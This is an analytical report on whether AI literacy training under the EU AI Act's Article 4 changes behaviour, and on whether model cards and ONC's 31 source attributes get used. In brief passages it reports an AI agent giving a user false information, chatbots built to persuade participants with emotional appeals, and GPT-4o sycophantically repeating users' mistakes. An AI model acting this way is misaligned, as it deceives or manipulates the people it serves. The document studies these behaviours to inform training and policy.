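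This is the clearest case of ignorance among the three kinds of misuse, because these users had no printed warning or official rule against asking. Still, they had some reason for doubt. Lemkin had caught the agent giving him false information earlier in the project, which may be why he tested its claim. The reporters could see that Grok was giving different people different answers.

Asking an AI system about its actions or answers can sometimes help. An agent with access to its own logs can often list the commands it ran, and a chatbot with web search can look for a case on a court's website. The user can then check the answer against the same log or page.

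## Trials of training and the legal duty to provide it

Many of the lawyers and police officers in these records had read, or could easily have read, a warning about the software they misused. Training requires more of people than reading a warning does. EU law now requires organisations to work on their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI with an understanding of its abilities, limits and possible harms. Several recent experiments have tested whether training changes what people do.

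### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to every provider and deployer of an AI system, including a small firm whose staff use an ordinary chatbot. It took effect in February 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. The German consultancy DATUREX reproduces the original text, and *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the amended text.

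| | From February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same |
| Factors to consider | Their knowledge, experience, education and training, the context, and the people on whom the organisation will use the system | The same |
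| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | No guaranteed level for any individual |
| Help from public bodies | None in this article | The European Commission and member states must support organisations, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

The duty is still binding, since organisations "shall" take measures under both versions. The old version didn't require a guarantee either, because "to their best extent" already allowed for people who don't learn. But organisations no longer have to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a one-hour course, and a quiz afterwards shows that half of them still can't explain what the credit score means. A regulator could have asked under the old wording why the bank stopped there, whereas the bank can now answer that it supported its staff's development. It still has to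 take their knowledge into account, so it would have trouble defending a decision to ignore the quiz.

Neither version requires anyone to teach affected persons. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes them, but the duty in Article 4 covers only people who work for the organisation. A loan applicant, for example, benefits from this duty only if the loan officer's training makes the officer more careful.

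Bundesnetzagentur says that organisations don't need standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer, and that authorities don't have to check their measures in advance. But it recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Under the old wording, the European Commission advised that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. That advice still makes sense, although it is now less clear what the measures have to achieve.

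### How strict the duty should be

The Commission had proposed a bigger change in November 2025, which was to drop the duty on companies and have governments encourage them to train their staff instead. The main argument for a voluntary approach is that organisations differ too much for a single rule. Bundesnetzagentur gives a similar reason for the lack of fixed formats, although it supports the duty. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, cites figures that show such differences, with 42% of enterprises using AI in Denmark but only 5.2% in Romania.

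Another argument against the old wording is that nobody could reliably measure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were designed for students and the general public, few had been checked beyond basic validity, and none had been tested across cultures. A regulator that wanted to penalise a company for insufficient literacy would have had no agreed way to prove it.

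Organisations that wanted to keep the duty got most of what they asked for. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed lawmakers' decision to adjust Article 4 instead of deleting it. AI Campus offers AI courses, so it benefits from a duty to train, but the worry behind its position is reasonable, since a busy employer may put off training that the law only encourages. A binding duty to "support" literacy has a similar weakness, because an employer can comply by showing staff a video that teaches them very little.

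Interface proposes stricter requirements for people whose use of AI has greater consequences. Everyone would get basic awareness training, people who need AI for their jobs would learn how their particular systems fail, and those who oversee high-risk systems would have their competence assessed at least once a year. The AI Act already has separate competence requirements for this last group, which the weaker Article 4 leaves in place. Interface opposes a certificate for now because, without a validated test, it could become a formality.

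There is little evidence of how companies comply. According to data.europa.eu, the Commission has a public repository of literacy practices collected through two surveys. The repository shows what some organisations do, but not how common training is, because companies that do nothing have no reason to send in an example. Interface cites an employer survey in which 77% of firms planned to train staff to work alongside AI, but this doesn't show how many did. Interface also warns that corporate courses often concentrate on productivity instead of AI's limits and possible harms.

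Interface also says that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. Taken literally, that claim has been too strong since July, because the article now requires only suitable measures, and a sensible course is a suitable measure. The claim is much more plausible if it means that no programme has been shown to achieve the article's purpose, which is to get people to use AI in an informed way.

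### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They choose the next token in a sentence, then imitate example answers, then pick the better of two responses, as in RLHF. After each choice they see a score change and read a short explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 141 US adults to take the tutorial and 133 to watch a video about the history of AI.

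Immediately afterwards, each person talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Across the three, people who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. The chatbot with no cause persuaded 32.4% of the untrained group. If the tutorial had its average effect there, that chatbot would have persuaded about 22% of the trained group.

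The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be tiny. Participants also knew that no money would change hands.

It's also unclear what the tutorial taught them. Besides explaining the stages of training, it gave examples of manipulative text, had people write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how a chatbot uses emotional appeals. Practising persuasion may help people notice it even if they don't understand how language models work. The history video included none of this material, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about language models from that of learning about persuasion. Fan and colleagues recommend a more closely matched comparison.

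The trained group rated its own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4, but this didn't explain the effect, because people with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded. Trust in AI didn't explain it either, since it fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Being persuaded isn't always a mistake, and the tutorial also seemed to reduce donations to the charity, a cause many people would support after careful thought. Among those who agreed to pay, the trained group gave more on average than the untrained group to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). This could be a sign of better judgement, but the groups were small and the money was imaginary.

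### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

The training was much longer in Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 doctors, who worked in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the course also had to include hands-on practice.

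The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors with the unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

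That average covers all six cases, including the three where both groups saw correct advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. The course was very useful if untrained doctors would have lost 30 points on average, but useless if they would have lost 14. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial of 60 doctors, also trained all its participants.

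Time may have mattered too. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes to read each case, decide on a diagnosis, give evidence for and against the diagnosis, and recommend further steps. A doctor who knows that a chatbot can be wrong may still not have time to check everything.

### A text, a video and a workshop

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), a study in Estonia, did have an untrained group. Some students in their last year of high school, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations.

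The text did not significantly reduce this over-reliance, and it led students to reject more of the correct recommendations, according to a summary from the University of Warwick. The students may have learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but knowing this would not have helped them tell which answers were wrong unless they solved the puzzles themselves.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training about a more specific failing, sycophancy, which is the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sixty adults, with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots, ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an imaginary emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

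All 60 participants watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a video of general tips for writing prompts, and the other 32 watched one on how to avoid sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

People whose first ranking was worse got worse advice from the chatbot, and the more of their mistakes it repeated, the worse their final ranking was. People may mistake such advice for an independent second opinion, even though part of it repeats their own first opinion.

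The special training solved only a small part of this. The chatbot became less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position in its own ranking, but it repeated wrong items about as often as before. Final rankings did not improve significantly in either group. Koyuturk and colleagues write in their abstract that the training improved the chatbot's advice, but the only improvement they report is that it copied positions less often.

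They conclude that the systems themselves need to change. Their explanation supports this conclusion. A language model may repeat a user's items simply because words already in the conversation become more likely to recur. Users can leave their ranking out of the first prompt, but they can hardly avoid mentioning it when they discuss it with the model.

The best results came from a trial in a French middle school, reported in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why they can be wrong. Pupils discussed common faults in chatbots' answers, then practised in small groups. They got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

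Two days later, all the pupils did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
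| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is large, and it is a difference in what the pupils did. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt was complete. But the gain in the final score was only about one point, so better habits improved the answers only to a limited extent.

The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and had no measure of the pupils' ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker on average than those who took it, their absence raised the workshop group's score. The comparison group had no alternative workshop, so some of the effect could come from two hours of extra attention.

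### People who know a little about AI

A short course might leave people worse off if it raised their confidence before their competence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a relevant experiment from 2022, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether pictures of aircraft showed a friendly or an enemy plane. Participants answered, got advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

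Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a single index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

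The pattern is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so people who changed their answers may well have corrected them. The index also measures exposure more than understanding. People scored higher if they had heard about AI from friends, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants got full marks on its two quiz questions. Participants also received no training, so the curve compares different people and doesn't show how one person changes as they learn more.

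*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later used the same task in one of the few comparisons with people who do receive training. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where all cadets learn about AI and military decisions, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

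Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but admit that they can't prove it. Their results count against AI knowledge as the reason, because in their statistical model, people with a higher score on the AI index were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the others got 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were all at one American academy while the others came from nine countries.

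The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm's advice differed from the participant's answer. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, which is nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds that should have included AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The count therefore probably includes many rounds in which participants gave the right answer, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it.

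Other research is mixed on whether knowing more about AI makes people more cautious. Tully and colleagues found in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were more enthusiastic about using AI, partly because it seemed magical to them. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues found that people who worked with AI overestimated how well they had done, and that those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

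These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things. A person who learns how chatbots work may find them less magical and use them less often, but feel more skilled when they do use them. In that case, the person is overconfident about their own work rather than about the chatbot. A course that teaches only the chatbot's faults would not reduce this overconfidence, and one that teaches clever prompts could increase it.

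### Which kind of training has the best support

A course can teach people how AI works, teach them when it fails, or let them practise and find out how they did. Most of the trials combined these approaches.

| Trial | How AI works | When it fails | Practice | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Yes | Yes | No | No significant fall in over-reliance |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Briefly, for both groups | Yes | No | Less exact copying of mistakes, but no better rankings |
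| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer people persuaded |
| Clerc and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | More follow-up questions and slightly better answers |
| Qazi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown, because all the doctors had training |

Practice has the best support of the training methods tested. In both trials that found clear benefits over a comparison group, people did something and saw the result, while a text and a set of videos achieved little. But there were only two such trials, and they also differed from the others in their participants, tasks and measures of success. No trial compared an explanation alone with the same explanation plus practice, which would show whether practice made the difference.

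There is hardly any evidence for teaching only how AI works. Fan and colleagues' tutorial combined this with a lesson in persuasion, and the French workshop combined it with practice in judging answers.

The practice probably has to resemble the work. The student developers who wrote poor explanations for patients had practised running explanation methods, but not writing for patients. Useful practice for a loan officer would be reviewing old cases in which the score turned out to be wrong, with feedback on the ones the officer missed. The pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study came closest to this, but they practised on prompts and faulty answers in general, not on a tool they would use every day.

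Several of these courses may have made people more sceptical of everything instead of better at spotting errors. The Estonian students rejected correct advice more often, and Fan and colleagues' participants seemed to resist the charity as well as the chatbot with no cause. Clerc and colleagues' pupils became more reluctant to accept suggested prompts, but the researchers couldn't establish that the pupils had become better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones.

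When a tool is usually right, training that makes people more sceptical of all its answers can lead them to reject more good answers than bad ones. Suppose a hypothetical tool gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If training lowers the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, people avoid five mistakes. If it also lowers the acceptance of right answers by just 2 points, they reject 19 good answers. That is worthwhile if a mistake could kill a patient and rejecting a good answer adds a minute of checking, but not if both do about the same harm.

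None of these trials tested ordinary staff who use AI at work for months, the people Article 4 is mainly about. The doctors were professionals, but they diagnosed written cases, and the other participants were pupils, cadets or adults recruited online. The longest known delay between training and test was two days, in the French school. An employer that trains its staff once a year needs the effect to last far longer, and through several updates to the product.

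### When people grade themselves

Employers often judge a course by asking participants what they learned, since this is cheap. Two of the trials show how this can mislead. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes towards AI had almost no relation to their scores on the exercises (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The workshop clearly changed how many follow-up questions pupils asked but barely changed their self-ratings, so a school that relied only on the questionnaire would have concluded that the workshop did almost nothing.

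Fan and colleagues' tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, which the paper describes as an improvement in literacy. But the ratings didn't predict who resisted persuasion, so a course could in principle raise them without changing behaviour. Participants also answered the questionnaire right after the tutorial had told them which capabilities they had acquired, which may have encouraged them to rate themselves highly.

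Article 4 may encourage employers to collect the least informative kind of evidence, because a company can keep attendance lists and satisfaction forms to show that it supported literacy. Bundesnetzagentur's advice on records mentions the type, content and length of training, and who took part. The regulator also recommends regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, but leaves the method to the company. A company could, for example, insert a few known errors into the AI output that staff review, and count how many they catch before the course and six months after it.

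## Documentation and whether anyone uses it

A provider can write down what an AI system is for and where it fails, and supply the document with the product. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for these documents since 2018. In December 2025 the US government proposed to stop requiring such a document for hospital software, partly because it had seen no evidence that anyone read it.

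### What the standard documents contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists the model's makers, version, uses, data and test results, along with ethical concerns and advice. It should give separate results for different groups of people and combinations of groups, because a single overall figure can hide a failure in one group. For example, a model that is right for 97% of 900 people and 77% of another 100 has an overall accuracy of 95%.

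A datasheet describes a dataset instead of a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. Its questions cover why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and who maintains it. A good datasheet would have given the lawyers in Balayn and colleagues' supply-chain example most of the information they needed.

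Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues proposed IBM's FactSheets at about the same time. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may combine several models. It is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets certain standards. The supplier fills in the FactSheet and the customer examines it.

Datasheets are for people who create or choose datasets, and FactSheets are for an AI service's customers. Model cards are only a page or two long, but Mitchell and colleagues hoped they would serve a much wider group, from developers and policymakers to the people a model affects.

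### One label, line by line

Sendak, Gao and colleagues designed Model Facts, a one-page label for clinicians, and published it in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020). Their example is for a Duke University hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label is for people who use the model, but most of its lines are at least as useful to someone deciding whether to buy the model.

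| Part of the label | What it contains for the sepsis model | What a buyer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | When the hospital approved and last updated the model | Which version would we get, and did you test that one? |
| Outcome and output | The probability of sepsis within four hours, recalculated hourly | Do we define sepsis in the same way? |
| Target population | Adults who come to the emergency department | Do you have results for our other wards? |
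| Training data | Records from Duke's hospital, 2014 to 2015 | How do our patients differ from Duke's? |
| Performance | Results from Duke, with the space for other hospitals still to be filled | Has anyone else tested it? |
| Directions | A nurse reviews high-risk patients with a doctor | Who would do this here, and how many alerts would they get? |
| Warnings | Not for intensive care without further evaluation, and no reasons given for high scores | Can we switch it off in intensive care? |
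| When to stop | Staff raise concerns, or the data change substantially | Who would notice? |

The blank section for test results from other hospitals may be the most useful part of the documentation. A sales brochure for a model that nobody had tested elsewhere would probably leave the subject out, and a buyer who didn't know about external validation (testing a model on patients from somewhere else) would not notice. With a fixed heading, that buyer can see that the results are missing and ask about them.

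External validation can considerably change a buyer's view of a tool. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. The model came from Epic, a large seller of hospital records software, and they tested it on patients at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it gave alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

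Sendak and colleagues' paper presents a design but does not test it on readers. Readers also can't answer most of the questions in the right-hand column from the label, so someone at the hospital still has to ask them and someone at the seller has to reply.

### Thirty-one items for every predictive tool

The US government has tried something similar on a national scale. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, developers of certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarises these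 as who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

A developer could comply and still give a buyer little information. If the developer had no external validation to report, for example, the software only had to indicate that this information was not available. A buyer still benefits from knowing this, for the same reason that the empty space on Duke's label is useful.

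ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December, would remove both requirements. According to ONC, developers reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while caring for patients. ONC also had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of it. It had seen no evidence that the requirement had improved care either, for example by leading a hospital to drop an untested algorithm. ONC concluded that its assumption that the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians "was incorrect".

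ONC's other reasons had little to do with readers. The rule covered developers of certified software but not other technology companies that sell similar tools, and ONC said it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. Developers also told ONC that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. A presidential order of January 2025 had directed agencies to review rules that might hinder American AI.

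The uneven coverage is the best of these arguments. A hospital choosing between a sepsis tool from its records supplier and one from a start-up would have had 31 items of information on the first and perhaps none on the second, making them hard to compare. But that would be true even if every committee read the cards. It is as much a reason to extend the requirement as to drop it, although perhaps only Congress or other agencies could have extended it.

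### What the evidence of non-use amounts to

ONC's evidence about clinicians came from an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records. These companies had to supply the information, so they had an interest in the answer, and the requirement was less than four months old when they wrote. But they may well be right, since a nurse responding to an alert is unlikely to read about training data first.

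The lack of public evidence of use is an even weaker reason to think that no one used the documents. It would matter only if someone would have reported their use, and it is hard to see who that would be. Hospitals don't normally announce that a committee has read a document. Researchers would have had less than a year to design, run and publish a study. The developers could probably have counted how often customers opened the items, but they wanted the requirement gone, so they had little reason to report that people were using them.

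ONC did have usage figures for other functions. To support removing a different requirement in the same proposal, it cited reports from three large developers covering 2024. In one year, Epic's customers used its software to reconcile 66 million medications between records. So developers can measure and report use, and ONC could have asked them for similar counts for the 31 items before deciding that nobody wanted them.

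Hospitals had also had little time to make the forecast savings. When ONC introduced the requirement, it estimated that hospitals would save up to $3 billion over ten years by choosing more sensitive sepsis models. In the proposal, it wrote that it understood such benefits were not being realised. A hospital that read the items in January 2025 might not have replaced its sepsis model by December, let alone measured the savings. The original forecast also deserves some scepticism, because ONC assumed, without showing, that hospitals would read, understand and act on the information.

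### The people the cards were for

In its reply to the proposal, the California Department of Justice wrote that providers it had spoken to confirmed that getting understandable and comprehensive information from developers is important. The hospitals in its inquiry had largely taken sellers' word that tools were unbiased. The department also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered a March 2025 survey rated AI transparency as important, and the coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

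The survey is weak evidence of demand, because people who join a coalition on responsible AI can be expected to favour transparency, and respondents to other surveys have rated every transparency feature as important. Adoption by the 36 health systems is better evidence, because adopting a card takes some effort. But people can want or have a card without using it to make a decision.

A stronger reply is that ONC looked at the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the information is meant for the teams that handle governance, purchasing and safety. In an invented hospital with 2,000 clinicians, a committee of eight approves new AI tools. If all eight read the 31 items and none of the clinicians did, only 0.4% of potential readers would have opened them, yet the items could have affected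 which tool all 2,000 clinicians used.

The reply doesn't fully answer ONC's statement about missing evidence, because that statement included administrators. The cards' supporters produced no counts either. The California letter responded to ONC's claim that nobody had used the cards by citing hospitals' wish for information. A hospital that had rejected a tool after reading its card would have been a very good example, but the letter didn't cite one.

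The letter argues that if providers have trouble with the cards, ONC should revise them instead of removing them. It also says that cards with inadequate or misleading information are of little use, and mentions a healthcare AI developer that settled with the Texas Attorney General over false claims to providers. That example supports keeping the cards but also shows their limits. A required list of items makes it harder for a seller to avoid a subject, but the seller can still give false answers.

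### The final rule

ONC finalised the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the requirement to supply the 31 items ends on 28 December. ONC scaled back much of the rest of its proposal. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14, revised seven and kept 39, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The $1.55 billion in savings is for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

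Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but gave three reasons for going ahead: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. However, many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several changes in the final rule but did not mention model cards.

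A hospital can still ask for all 31 items in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group with its own AI committee can probably get them. A small hospital would have received the information without asking under the old rule, but now it may lack the bargaining power to get it or may not know the list exists.

### What logs could show, and what would take a trial

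Usage logs could have settled part of the dispute with little effort. Each developer's software would have recorded which item someone opened, when, and whether that person was a clinician, a manager or a member of a safety team. If ONC had picked 100 hospitals at random and found no openings at any of them, that would have been evidence of non-use, because ONC could have been 95% confident that anyone had opened an item at fewer than about 3% of all hospitals.

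The logs would miss some readers, though, such as purchasing committees, which choose a tool before the hospital installs it and may read the information in a document from the sales team. A short survey of committees, or a search of their minutes, would therefore need to supplement the logs. A high count would not prove that the cards were useful either, since staff might open every item once to complete a checklist.

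A trial could test whether cards lead to better choices. Researchers could ask hospital committees to choose between two sepsis tools, one of which looks better in its sales material but has never been tested on patients like theirs. Half of the committees, picked at random, would also get the 31 items. The researchers would compare how many in each half chose the weaker tool, and how many asked for a test on local patients before deciding. A third group could get only the five or six most important items, to see whether the length of the list puts readers off.

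ONC could also have learned from the repeal by ending the requirement for some products a year before the others, but the requirement ends for every product on the same day. Hospitals that keep asking for the information will differ from those that don't in size, money and interest in AI, so comparing them later will be of little use for judging the cards' effects.

Even a perfect card describes a tool before the hospital uses it, so it cannot include what only monitoring can reveal. In another federal programme, Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the programme that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%, which means that reviewers approved 58%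 of the requests the AI had not. That may be how the system should work, if the AI is meant to pass anything doubtful to a person. Either way, the developers could not have put that figure in a card before the programme began. They could have stated that they earn part of the savings from denials, which is the kind of fact the item on funding was meant to bring out.

### Documents in the hands of readers

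Studies outside hospitals give some idea of how documentation affects people who have it. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a problem. Eleven of them also got a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

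This is direct evidence that a document can prompt questions readers might not otherwise have raised. But the engineers were in a study, with the datasheet at hand and someone listening. A busy buyer may never open it. Even when people mention a problem, they may not act on it.

Piorkowski, Richards and Hind tested a way of producing FactSheets in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022). The method is based on the view that no single template suits every reader, so developers first find out what their own readers need and then design a template for them. A healthcare AI team tried it on several models. The developers had no training in user-centred design, but they could follow the method and produced a template that met their readers' needs and could be reused for other models. The study covered only one team and did not measure whether reading the FactSheets helped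 anyone make better decisions.

The ordinary model card seems to suit specialists best. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) wrote *Interactive Model Cards* because analysts without training in machine learning increasingly use language models whose documentation is written for experts. They interviewed 30 people in two rounds, showing them standard cards and interactive ones that let readers try the model on their own examples. Readers who try examples can find a fault without knowing the technical term for it, but those who try only easy examples may become too confident in the model.

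In a much larger study in 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Like the student developers who wrote explanations for patients, they mostly documented what they already knew. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of these models rose somewhat afterwards. A card may therefore affect which model people choose, but downloads don't measure whether they chose well. People may have taken a full card as a sign that someone was maintaining the model.

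### How much the largest developers disclose

Readers can use only what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM, which invented FactSheets, got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models and the effects of that use.

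Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the averages don't compare like with like. The spread between companies in the same year is more informative. A score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, which makes it harder for the others to argue that secrecy is unavoidable. (IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value disclosure more than the public does.)

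The index measures what companies publish, not whether anyone reads it, so a company could score 100 with documents that no customer opens. A hospital's purchasing team might learn more from one page about its own patients than from a high score.

### Designs for people who don't know what to ask

A list of questions is the simplest aid for an inexperienced buyer. In 2020 the technology unit of Britain's National Health Service published *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, built around ten questions. The ECLAIR guidelines (2021) offer a more detailed list for hospitals buying AI that reads medical images. ONC's 31 items can serve as another, even after the requirement ends. These proposals are sensible, but they aren't backed by trials showing that buyers who used them chose better tools. A list also helps only buyers who look for one, unlike a required label, which comes with the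 product.

Researchers have done a little testing of separate versions for different roles. The FactSheets case study suggests that developers can write for a particular reader if they first ask that reader what they need. Nahar and colleagues' second experiment showed that naming the reader is not enough. For a sepsis tool, the purchasing committee might get the full list of items, the safety team the monitoring plan, and the nurse two lines about when to ignore the alert. These studies did not compare separate versions with a single document for everyone.

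Warnings at the moment of use have the most evidence, but it is mixed. People trust a chatbot's answer less when it begins with "I am not sure". But police arrested Robert Williams even though the search result had a warning printed on it, and hospital staff see so many warnings that they learn to dismiss them, including the necessary ones. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were probably unnecessary.

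Requiring people to do something before they see an AI's advice seems to work better than giving them something to read. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. A hospital could similarly have doctors record a first impression before the software shows the risk score. That takes extra time with every patient, so the hospital would have to decide which tools are risky enough to justify it. To decide that, it would need much of the information in the 31 items.
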